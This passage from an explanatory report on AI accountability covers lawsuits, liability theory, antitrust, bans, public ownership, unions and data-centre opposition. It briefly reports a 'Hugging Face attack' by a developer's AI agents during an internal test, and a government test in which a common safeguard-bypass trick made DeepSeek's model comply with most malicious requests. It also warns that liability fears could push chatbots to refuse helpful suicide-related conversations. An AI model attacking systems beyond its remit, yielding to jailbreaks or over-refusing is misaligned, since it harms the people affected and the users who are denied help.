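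The verdicts closest to the chatbot cases are about social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively as a child. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that her lawyers focused on how the companies designed the apps, not on what other users had posted. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. A day earlier a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users.

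In June the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* quotes her court's finding that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". Meta expects to win on appeal. If it loses, lawyers for the families suing OpenAI will have a tested strategy, though they will still have to separate a chatbot's design from its words.

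In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver had been relying on Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, and ordered the company to pay $243 million. The case shows that jurors may blame a maker as well as a careless user, which weakens a defence based on misuse.

### What litigation leaves hidden

Settlements can compensate families while keeping evidence from the public. The agreement in *Garcia* is confidential, and it ended the case before a jury could see the companies' internal records. The conversations that OpenAI cites in its defence in *Raine* are under seal. There are good reasons to keep a dead child's private messages out of the newspapers, but the same secrecy can hide what a company's engineers knew.

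Class settlements are more open because a judge has to approve them and class members must be able to read the terms, which is why the figures in *Bartz* are public. Campaigners can also insist on public terms. When the ACLU settled with Clearview AI in 2022 over the company's collection of photos of faces from the internet, Clearview publicly agreed not to sell access to its database to most private businesses in the United States. It could still sell to police forces outside Illinois. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, so none of these agreements establishes what the law requires of other developers.

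Many users have also given up their right to sue in court by agreeing to an *arbitration clause*, under which a private arbitrator decides the dispute, usually confidentially and one customer at a time. A mother told US senators in September 2025 that Character Technologies had tried to force her family's case into arbitration and had pointed to terms limiting its liability to $100. The company denied asserting such a limit.

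These clauses don't always work. According to a Bot Mutiny report, xAI failed to force customers into arbitration over automatic renewals of a Grok subscription because its sign-up page didn't display the terms conspicuously enough. A company can fix that by redesigning the page. The clauses are also harder to enforce against those who never signed up, such as Suzanne Adams's estate.

Cost keeps many of the people the movement cares about most from suing. Suppose the supermarket job paid $45,000 a year and the applicant found similar work after three months. She would have lost about $11,000, and a statistician who can test hiring software may cost ten times that. Employment law can make the losing company pay her lawyer, but the lawyer has to finance the case for years and will get nothing if it fails. Lawyers therefore prefer cases that involve deaths, large groups or fixed damages. Smaller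 injuries go to court mainly when an advocacy group pays. One such group, Tech Justice Law (2026), represents several of the families suing OpenAI.

A single successful lawsuit may barely affect a company's finances. Meta's share of the Los Angeles award is 70 percent, or $4.2 million. The Nation puts the company's 2025 profit at roughly $165 million a day, so Meta earned that amount in about 37 minutes. But thousands of similar cases are pending. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won as much from Meta, it would owe $12.6 billion, or 76 days' profit. A company that expects such losses will change its products without waiting for more verdicts, and some have done so before any verdict. OpenAI restricted what ChatGPT may discuss with minors after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025.

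### Liability instead of regulation

Some of the strongest support for suing AI companies comes from people who dislike regulation. Judge Glock (Judge is his first name) is director of research at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. In an essay that Bloom excerpts in the institute's newsletter, he argues that courts can make AI safer without new bureaucracies. He says the laboratories should pay for the damage their models cause because they are the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

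Suppose a developer can spend $2 million a year on a safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. The safeguard prevents $3 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth buying. In theory, a developer that has to pay for accidents will buy it without being told to, and will skip safeguards that cost more than they save. A regulator would need the same figures to decide which safeguards to require, and probably only the developer has them.

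The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that the threat of lawsuits is too weak when a developer can't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue. A developer with only $100 million can't lose more than that, so the $2 million safeguard saves it only $600,000 and it won't buy it. A rich developer won't buy it either if only one victim in five manages to sue. Regulation is the better tool in both cases. OpenAI can pay for most accidents, but a start-up may not be able to, and nobody could pay for the catastrophes that existential-risk advocates fear. Discrimination often goes unpunished because applicants don't know that software rejected them, and so don't sue.

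Law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution for catastrophes. When a small accident shows that a much larger one was possible, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the risk the company imposed on everyone else. The Hugging Face attack would be a natural candidate for such damages. But jurors would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, which would revive the dispute over false precision.

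The opposing argument is that liability discourages useful products, because developers pay for all the harm they cause but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose a medical chatbot does its users $100 million worth of good and $10 million worth of harm. If its maker keeps 2 percent of the benefit, the share that Nordhaus estimated for innovators in general, it earns $2 million. Full liability would cost it $10 million, so it would withdraw the chatbot, leaving users $90 million worse off. A company that can raise its prices will keep more than 2 percent, but developers of free or open-weight models can't do this.

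Lawsuits can drive suppliers out of a market. In the 1980s, suits over a whooping-cough vaccine drove out most American manufacturers, and in 1986 Congress set up a fund to compensate injured children instead. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) studied how suits over faulty jaw implants made plastics suppliers wary of the whole implant industry. Inventors patented fewer new implants afterwards, including kinds unrelated to jaws. Companies that rent out AI models occupy a similar place in the supply chain to those plastics suppliers, and they may refuse to serve hospitals or schools if they become liable for everything their customers build.

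Liability can also encourage innovation by giving companies a reason to invent safer products. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that American manufacturers with moderate liability costs did more research than those with low ones, and that only very high costs reduced it. It is unknown where AI companies fall in this range. They have paid very little for injuries so far, and the pending suits have not visibly slowed the release of new models, so a chilling effect on AI innovation is still a prediction.

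A developer that fears lawsuits over suicide may make its chatbot refuse to discuss the subject at all, even with people whom a careful conversation would help. Nobody would sue over those refusals, so no court would hear about them. Judges could reduce this danger by applying a negligence standard, under which a company is liable for a death only if it failed to take the precautions a competent developer would have taken. Families would find this standard harder to meet than strict liability, and they would depend even more on discovery to learn which precautions the company had considered and rejected.

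## Competition law, bans and public ownership

A company that fails an audit or pays damages usually keeps its models, data centres and customers. Part of the accountability movement therefore wants to go further, with structural remedies, which change who owns or controls something, and bans on using AI for particular purposes. Neither requires an injured person to discover what happened and find a lawyer. A ban on automatic rejections would protect the supermarket applicant even if she never learned that software had scored her.

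| Measure | What it changes | Who can order it | Use on AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of partnerships | Who may control a developer | Competition agencies and courts | Studies, but no blocked deal among the largest |
| Antitrust remedies | Contracts, access to data, sometimes ownership | Courts, after a violation | Google search case, 2025 |
| Separation of cloud and models | Who may own both | Legislatures, or courts after a violation | None |
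| Model deletion | Whether a company may keep a model | FTC and courts | Several small companies and a few large ones |
| Ban on a use | What anyone may do with AI | Cities, states, the EU | Common, with several reversals |
| Supervision of charities | Who controls a non-profit's assets | State attorneys general | OpenAI, 2025 |
| Public ownership | Who owns companies or computers | Legislatures | Public computers, but no AI wealth fund |

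### Cloud companies and the developers they finance

In January 2025 FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, an unusually detailed account of how cloud companies finance AI developers, based partly on internal documents. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion.

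Much of the money that cloud companies invest in AI developers returns to them as payment for cloud services. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and $3 billion on Google's. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the investor's services. If each dollar of services costs the investor 60 cents to provide, the investor gets a $4 billion stake at a net cost of $2.4 billion. One cloud company noted that if its AI partner failed, it could rent the computers to someone else or use them itself.

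The staff found other terms that tie the two sides together, though not in every partnership:

- A developer may not release a model to its own customers before offering it on the investor's cloud, or keep a much better version for itself.
- The investor may test the developer's core technology and in some cases sell it.
- The investor sees confidential figures on the developer's finances and customers.
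- One investor planned to train its own models on its partner's output.

The published version hides most of the names, so outsiders often can't tell who agreed to what. The staff worried that developers would find it hard to change suppliers, and that rival developers might not get enough computing power. In a blog post on the findings, the FTC quotes a cloud company's employee who complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce chips.

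The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) supported publishing the contract terms but objected to the chapter on possible harms, arguing that a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry. Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman three days later, also wanted the agency to stop large technology companies from controlling AI developers to blunt competition. In August 2025, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the study's significance as uncertain.

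Britain's competition authority looked at all three partnerships and concluded that it could not review any of them as a merger. Merger law generally applies when one company gains control or influence over another, and a developer can become dependent on a supplier without the supplier gaining either. But dependence can also weaken without a government order. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI with computing power, and a week later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. OpenAI had also promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft, so it was still closely tied to its first partner.

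### The Google search ruling

The most important antitrust ruling for AI so far came in a case about online search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly through exclusive contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* counts only two mentions of ChatGPT in the 286-page decision.

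By the time Mehta chose the remedies in September 2025, chatbots had become central to the case. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) explains that he showed restraint partly because he thought chatbots might weaken Google's monopoly without a court's help. But he also feared that Google would use its dominance in search to dominate AI, so he extended the remedies to AI products.

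According to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*, Google may no longer make exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. A phone maker that installs Gemini can therefore install ChatGPT too. Google must also share some search index and user interaction data with qualifying rivals, and supply them with search results. This could help AI companies because chatbots need to search for information to answer questions about current events, and building a good search index is expensive.

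Mehta declined to order Google to sell Chrome or to stop paying Apple and others for default placement. Once the government has proved a violation, courts resolve doubts about the remedy in its favour, but Mehta still required evidence that each measure was justified. He rejected the payment ban because he expected it to harm other companies, such as browser makers that depend on Google's payments.

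The two sides then disagreed about what counts as an AI product. The government's definition covered anything that uses generative AI, which would have included features of Gmail and Google Photos. Google proposed narrower categories. Mehta's opinion of 5 December, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), limited the definition to products for which answering questions on a wide variety of topics is a principal function. He named OpenAI among the companies that should have no trouble qualifying for the data every year. The judgment lasts six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025).

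Google's rivals have gained little from the search antitrust ruling so far. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that the remedies took effect on 3 February, but by late May Google had shared no data because nobody had settled the licence terms, privacy safeguards or rules on who qualifies. Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026) reports that Judge Mehta was still worried about the delays at a hearing on 30 October.

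An appeals court will hear the case in January 2027 (Perlman (2026), *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). Google wants the whole ruling overturned or, failing that, AI companies denied access to the data, because it says they are succeeding without its help. The states that sued alongside the government want a ban on default payments. Without one, they argue, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid (2026), *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Their argument is strong because a payment that no rival can match can keep rivals out even if it isn't exclusive. But a ban would also let Google keep the billions of dollars a year that it now pays to Apple and others.

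### Separating the cloud from the models

In 2024 the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed rules for AI modelled on those for railways and other utilities. One would stop companies from owning businesses at several layers of the AI stack. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines could charge rival mines more or make them wait for wagons. A cloud company that makes its own models has a similar reason to favour them when chips are scarce.

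Competition authorities have studied the cloud market for years. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a Vanderbilt University report, draws on inquiries by the FTC, a congressional committee and Britain's communications regulator. But nobody has ordered a separation. A court could order one only after finding a violation that justified it, so a general rule would need legislation.

Separation would have drawbacks. Google designs its chips, data centres and models together, which may make its AI cheaper. Investments from Amazon and Google helped Anthropic become a serious competitor to OpenAI, and a strict separation rule might have prohibited them.

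Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would make large companies separate their AI businesses from everything else, under FTC supervision. But the bill counts data centres, chips and models as AI businesses, so Google could keep all three in one company once it had separated them from search and advertising. This differs from the separation Narechania and Sitaraman want, and it would leave cloud companies free to favour their own models.

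The bill's 90-day deadline is also unrealistic. AT&T had almost two years to split off its local telephone companies after agreeing to do so in 1982.

### Would more companies be more dangerous?

Some people who fear catastrophe from AI prefer a few large developers, because a regulator can watch five companies more easily than fifty and because each additional developer adds to the risk. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance per year of causing a disaster, independently of the others. With five developers, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent a year. With ten, it is about 18 percent. If the new companies are poorer or more rushed, the risk rises further.

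Some evidence suggests that newcomers can be less careful. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common trick to get round the safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The administration had asked the centre to assess Chinese AI as a rival, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to bias alone. However, the developer whose agents attacked Hugging Face was one of the richest in the world.

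Other harms are worse when there are fewer companies. If ten vendors each supply hiring software to a tenth of employers, an applicant whom one program wrongly marks down can still apply to the other nine-tenths. If one vendor supplies them all, the same mistake may keep her out of work altogether.

The effect also depends on how a government splits a company. Separating Google's cloud business from its models would leave the number of model developers unchanged, while splitting OpenAI in two would add one. The calculation about disasters is therefore an argument against breaking up model developers, but only a weak one against separating them from their suppliers. Competition law can cause a different problem for safety, because rivals that agree to delay their models may be accused of acting as a cartel. A government that wanted a joint slowdown might have to order it or grant an exemption.

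### Deleting models

A company that has to delete unlawfully collected data can still profit from a model it trained on that data, so the FTC has sometimes ordered companies to delete the models too. It issued such an order against Cambridge Analytica in 2019, but its January 2021 order against Everalbum is the better example for AI.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, used some of them to train face-recognition software, and kept photos after users closed their accounts. In a settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a new model that used none of the app's data, so the order probably had little effect on its business.

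The FTC has used the remedy several times since. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to delete algorithms built on data collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 Amazon's Ring agreed to delete models derived from customers' home-security videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully. The Rite Aid settlement also required deletion.

Deletion orders appeal to an agency that usually can't fine a company for a first offence, because they take away what the company gained. But the company's loss depends on what the model cost to train, and can be out of proportion to the offence. Training one of the largest models can cost more than $100 million, and a few thousand unlawful photographs might be a tiny part of its data. Researchers are working on ways to remove the influence of particular data without retraining, but success is hard to prove. If a model's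 weights are open, an order can't retrieve the copies from everyone who downloaded them.

No American court or agency appears to have ordered the destruction of a leading language model. The *New York Times* asked for that when it sued OpenAI. The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy its pirated books but not its models.

### Bans that lasted and bans that did not

San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using face recognition in May 2019, and more than a dozen other American cities soon followed. A city council can pass such a ban without proving that anyone broke the law and without the vendor's cooperation.

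Several of the bans did not last. Virginia effectively banned local police from using face recognition in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, a year later. New Orleans banned it in December 2020 but, after a rise in murders, let police use it to investigate violent crimes from 2022. California's moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. Bans passed during the protests of 2020 were evidently easier to repeal once voters were more worried about crime.

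Police have also found ways round the rules. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A year later it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private network of face-recognition cameras, although the city's rules did not allow such general surveillance. A ban needs records of searches and someone to inspect them, as an audit law does.

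Supporters of police face recognition can point to a 2024 study of 268 American cities, led by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson, which found that violent crime fell more in cities whose police adopted the technology. Those cities may also have changed their policing in other ways at the same time. In 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a false face recognition match. As part of a 2024 settlement, they agreed not to arrest people based on face recognition alone.

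Detroit's rule should prevent some wrongful arrests and still allow police to find suspects. It doesn't address the objection that a perfectly accurate system lets police track anyone. The EU's AI Act tries to address this by banning police from identifying people in public places in real time, with exceptions for searches for missing people, imminent threats and suspects in serious crimes. Cameras that search for one suspect have to scan everybody who walks past, so the exceptions may determine how much surveillance the ban prevents.

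### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI was founded as a charity in 2015 and later set up a for-profit company under its control. The company capped investors' returns, and any profit above the cap was to go to the charity. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the charity would have given up control in exchange for shares.

A charity can't simply give its assets to investors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could go to court to protect the charity. More than 60 non-profits, unions and other groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the plan and have OpenAI transfer the charity's assets to independent non-profits. A separate group of former employees and academics asked both attorneys general to keep the charity in control. The requests partly conflict, because the first group wanted OpenAI's wealth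 used for the public and the second wanted the charity to use its power over the technology.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all. The attorneys general allowed the restructuring on 28 October, on several conditions:

- The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
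- The foundation's safety committee can require precautions and stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of major changes.

The foundation received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises enough. Microsoft received about 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. Investors' profits are no longer capped. The FTC's staff had noted reports that Microsoft's cap was $92 billion. If OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders hoped, the foundation will have given up a very large sum.

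The coalition's main worry about control also remains. The foundation's directors were supposed to supervise the company, but at the time of the restructuring all but one of them also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. The foundation has promised to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, less than 1 percent of the original value of its shares.

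Elon Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether the restructuring was lawful, because the jury found that he had sued too late. The Hugging Face attack tested the restructuring in practice. The agents did their damage during an internal test, so the safety committee's power to stop a release did not help. The committee could have required better precautions for such tests, and its members should have to explain what they knew about the tests. Bonta's lawsuit over the attack, as reported, does not rely on the conditions he negotiated a year earlier.

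### Sanders's wealth fund

Sanders's bill would give the public half ownership of the largest AI companies. He argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it creates should benefit everyone.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI. They would pay it once in newly issued shares, and again whenever they issued more. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 new ones for the Treasury. The Treasury would then own half of the company. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

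*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that a 5 percent annual payment would give every American more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which does come to more than $1,000 each for about 340 million people. But the bill prohibits payments that would require the fund to sell shares. If the money had to come from dividends alone, the companies would need to pay out $700 billion a year, because only half would go to the fund. S&P 500 companies together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024, and many AI developers pay none.

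Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from lists supplied by congressional leaders, would vote the fund's shares and choose directors for each company. Those directors could put workers' welfare, public safety and the environment ahead of profit without being sued for it. With exactly half the votes, the commissioners could block most decisions but would need other shareholders' support to pass their own.

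To limit political control, the bill allows no more than four commissioners from one party, lets the president remove commissioners only for cause, and requires them to publish their votes. These protections may be weaker than they look, because in 2025 the Supreme Court repeatedly let Trump dismiss members of agencies with similar protections while lawsuits over the dismissals continued.

American Action Forum warns that AI companies would compete for the government's favour. It also warns that directors with the same goals at rival companies would reduce competition, although the bill forbids them to coordinate. It points out that the Trump administration has already taken stakes in more than a dozen companies without anything like Sanders's commission. Some supporters of public control also worry about abuse. The writer Gil Durán told Truthout that private companies should not be in charge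 of technology as dangerous as AI's makers claim it is, but acknowledged that government control could go badly under another far-right president.

The case for public ownership is stronger on sharing wealth than on preventing harm. Public ownership could also make the government a worse regulator. If every voter received $1,000 a year from AI companies, a pause in training that lowered the companies' share prices would cost every household money. A government that owned AI companies would also still be one of their customers. Michigan's fraud detector and the Dutch SyRI system were already under public control, and that did not make either one easier to challenge.

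Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The new Democratic majorities improve its chances of a hearing, but Trump could veto it. The general idea of a public wealth fund has support in the industry. The bill quotes proposals for one from OpenAI and Anthropic, though neither quotation endorses giving the public half of each company.

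### Public computers

Governments can also build their own AI infrastructure, which gives researchers an alternative without taking anything from existing owners. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model trained on a public supercomputer. They published its training methods and documented its data, so outsiders can examine far more of it than of ChatGPT.

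Apertus was well behind the best commercial models. The Swiss machine has about 10,000 Nvidia chips, while the largest private data centres have hundreds of thousands. Public computers also leave governments dependent on Nvidia. In the United States, the pilot National AI Research Resource has given researchers access to computing power since 2024, but some of it comes from Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies that the researchers may want to study.

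California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, with a report due by January 2027. The legislature would still have to fund it. Even a modest cluster could let university researchers test models and repeat companies' experiments without asking a cloud company for credits. This would help auditors more than it would threaten the companies' market power.

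## Unions, data workers and data-centre opponents

Unions, data workers and opponents of data centres sometimes have the power to stop people from using an AI system, because they control something that AI companies or their customers need. Workers can withhold labour, towns can refuse land, regulators can delay a power connection, and voters can remove officials who ignore them. A public computer would let researchers test an AI system, but it would not let them stop anyone from using it.

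A group has more leverage when what it withholds is harder to replace. A film studio can't easily find thousands of experienced screenwriters outside the union, but a company that outsources data labelling can move the contract to another country. Complaints that withhold nothing are easier to ignore. *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) describes one such complaint, a 2025 letter in which more than 1,000 Amazon employees asked the company to power its AI with clean energy and keep it out of surveillance and deportation.

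### What screenwriters won

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. The contract that ended the strike was among the first in any industry to set detailed rules on generative AI. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the clauses.

Their main effect is to stop studios from using AI to pay writers less. Suppose the minimum fees are an invented $100,000 for a screenplay and $35,000 for a rewrite. Without the contract, a studio could generate a rough script, hire a writer to "rewrite" it and save $65,000. Under the contract, the AI script doesn't count as assigned material, so the studio owes the full $100,000 plus the supplement due to a writer who starts from scratch. The AI script can't reduce the writer's screen credit either. If the studio then hires a second writer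 to revise the first writer's version, it pays the ordinary rewrite fee.

A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI. It can't require them to write with a program such as ChatGPT, but they may use one if the studio agrees, and the result counts as their own work. The studio may still require software that doesn't write scripts, such as a plagiarism checker.

The contract does not settle whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, and both sides reserved their rights on the question. It also does not plainly ban studios from generating a script with AI. The WGA summary says that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", but the contract says only that AI's output is not literary material, and includes a promise not to use AI text to evade the rules.

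The AI clauses also protect the fee for a script but don't guarantee that there will be as many scripts to write. Another part of the contract does more to protect jobs by requiring at least six writers on most series of 13 or more episodes. But this doesn't apply if a single writer is hired to write the whole series, and AI might make it easier for one person to do that.

### Later contracts

The writers gained little more on AI in 2026. Their new contract, which runs until May 2030, keeps the earlier rules and requires studios to notify the union if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. According to the WGA, the union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but the studio doesn't have to pay. Unions have to divide their bargaining power among all their members' needs, and the WGA had made its health fund a priority. It won about $280 million in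 new contributions to the fund from the companies.

Actors got a stronger rule on paper. Under the 2026 contract of SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, producers who want a wholly AI-generated performer must show that it would bring "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*). The union expects this test and an arbitration provision to confine AI performers to a handful of cases (RightsTech, *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve Four-Year Deal With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, 2026). Whether they do depends on what the first arbitrators decide, because the contract doesn't define "significant additional value".

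A strike can also backfire if AI can do some of the strikers' work. Clarissa Redwine, a former employee of the crowdfunding company Kickstarter, told Truthout that its workers won a minimum salary and kept their four-day week, but were on strike for so long that managers had time to experiment with AI. Mass layoffs followed. This is one participant's account, and the company might have cut jobs anyway, but the case suggests that unions will find it easier to win rules on AI before it can replace their members.

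### California's law on firing by software

Most American workers have no union contract, so unions also lobby for laws that cover everyone. The California Federation of Labor Unions backed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The law takes effect in July 2027.

National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* describes limits on using automated systems to fire or discipline employees. An employer may not base either decision solely on a system's output. If the employer relies "primarily" on the output, a person must check it against evidence such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses, and the employer can't use an output that fails the check. The employee must get written notice and can ask for a description of the data the system used about them.

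California's SB 947 doesn't define "primarily", and a similar gap helped employers avoid New York City's audit law. But once someone shows that software played a part in a dismissal, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. The penalty is small, at $500 per violation. An employer that unlawfully fired 200 people would owe $100,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation, though public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

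Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. He objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even innocuous tools, according to Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. The bill's supporters made large concessions to get his signature. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that the earlier version covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, and usually required notice before an employer used the software. The new law would therefore not help the supermarket applicant unless she was hired.

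A union can waive SB 947 in a contract, as long as the contract does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic discrimination. This lets a union trade the legal minimum for something its members want more, although a weak union might give it up for little in return.

From January 2027, a companion law, SB 951, will require employers that must give notice of a mass layoff to say whether automation was a substantial cause, which jobs it affects and what kind of technology is involved. The state will publish summaries, which researchers could use to test Vertesi and colleagues' claim that companies blame AI for ordinary restructuring.

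### Data workers in Kenya

Workers who label data or moderate content usually have less leverage than screenwriters, because they work for a contractor rather than directly for the technology company. They have still organised in Kenya, where more than 150 moderators and data workers voted to form a union in Nairobi in May 2023. In February 2025, 339 workers founded the Data Labelers Association, Computer Weekly (2026) reports. It had almost 900 members by May 2026, according to Molnar. The association campaigns for transparent contracts and fair conditions, and offers members mental-health support.

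The best-known Kenyan lawsuits were brought by people who moderated Facebook posts. Daniel Motaung did this work for Sama, the contractor that later employed Mophat Okinyi. In 2022 he sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, saying he had been exposed to traumatic material without proper support and fired for trying to organise his colleagues. In 2023 more than 180 other moderators sued over losing their jobs when Sama stopped moderating for Meta. They also said Meta's next contractor had refused to hire them.

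Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because it did not operate in the country. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024 and let both cases proceed. Later that year, lawyers filed medical reports diagnosing more than 140 of the moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. The ruling lets the workers pursue their claims against the company at the top of the supply chain, which matters to AI data workers in the same position. But settlement talks failed in 2023, and no court appears to have awarded the moderators damages.

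Meta's moderation work later moved to a contractor in Ghana, where workers were preparing lawsuits of their own by April 2025. As long as a client can move the work, a union in one country can discourage bad conditions there without ending them elsewhere. An agreement covering all of a company's contractors would be harder for the company to avoid, but workers in several countries would have to organise at the same time.

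### Resistance outside the United States

The Nairobi association appears on the AI Resist List, a public database launched on 20 May 2026 with support from DAIR, the British non-profit We and AI, and the Refugee Law Lab at York University in Canada. Molnar, who helped create it, says two journalists did the first search: Wael Qarssifi, who is from Syria, and Verónica Martínez, who works on the US-Mexico border. They looked for cases in Arabic and Spanish as well as English. The team contacted every group before publication and left out any that did not consent. It made one exception, for a person it could not reach but whose case a lawsuit had documented.

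Nearly six in ten of the entries tied to a region come from what the team calls the Global Majority, roughly Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. They vary widely in method and result:

- In Japan, a union petitioned a Tokyo labour commission to make IBM disclose the data its AI used to help set wages. The two sides settled, with agreements in the union's favour.
- In Uruguay, campaigners demanded information about a proposed Google data centre that promised 50 jobs.
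- In the Philippines, digital workers' organisations formed a coalition to seek a say in AI policy and record the harm AI does in outsourced office work.
- In Quilicura, Chile, residents posed as a chatbot for 12 hours and answered 25,000 questions from 68 countries, to make users think about the water and labour behind real ones.

The Japanese case comes closest to accountability in Bovens's sense, because a public body could question IBM about a particular use of AI. The Chilean project got attention but imposed no duty on anyone.

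The list shows that resistance is more varied and widespread than American news coverage suggests. But readers can't tell from it how often resistance succeeds, because supporters chose the entries and nobody knows how many campaigns they missed. Even when a success is well documented, its cause can be unclear. Computer Weekly cites Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, which abandoned a planned high-tech district in Toronto after long public opposition, but the company blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic.

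### A data centre from zoning to electricity bills

Opponents of data centres are more likely to succeed than most data workers, because a data centre needs a physical site and the approval of several public bodies. The details differ by state, but residents can usually intervene at four stages.

| Stage | Who decides | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Land and tax breaks | City council or county board | Speak at hearings, petition for a vote, sue over secrecy |
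| Environmental permits | State agency | Comment, challenge the permit in court |
| Grid connection | Utility, sometimes a regional grid operator | Little directly, except oppose new power lines or plants |
| Electricity rates | State commission, or the board of a cooperative | Take part in rate cases, vote where members are elected |

The first stage can pass quickly, as it did in Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people. Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026), relaying reporting by *Fortune*, says residents learned of a planned $3 billion AI campus roughly three weeks before the council approved it in September 2025. Construction began the same month. Opponents then drafted a measure requiring independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. In August 2026 they collected 91 signatures in three days, more than twice the number they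 needed.

Voters rejected the measure that November, with 325 of 430 votes against it. By then the campus had been under construction for more than a year. A victory for the opponents might not have stopped it, because state laws often protect projects that have already been approved. The Harwood campaigners said they cared more about the process than about this building.

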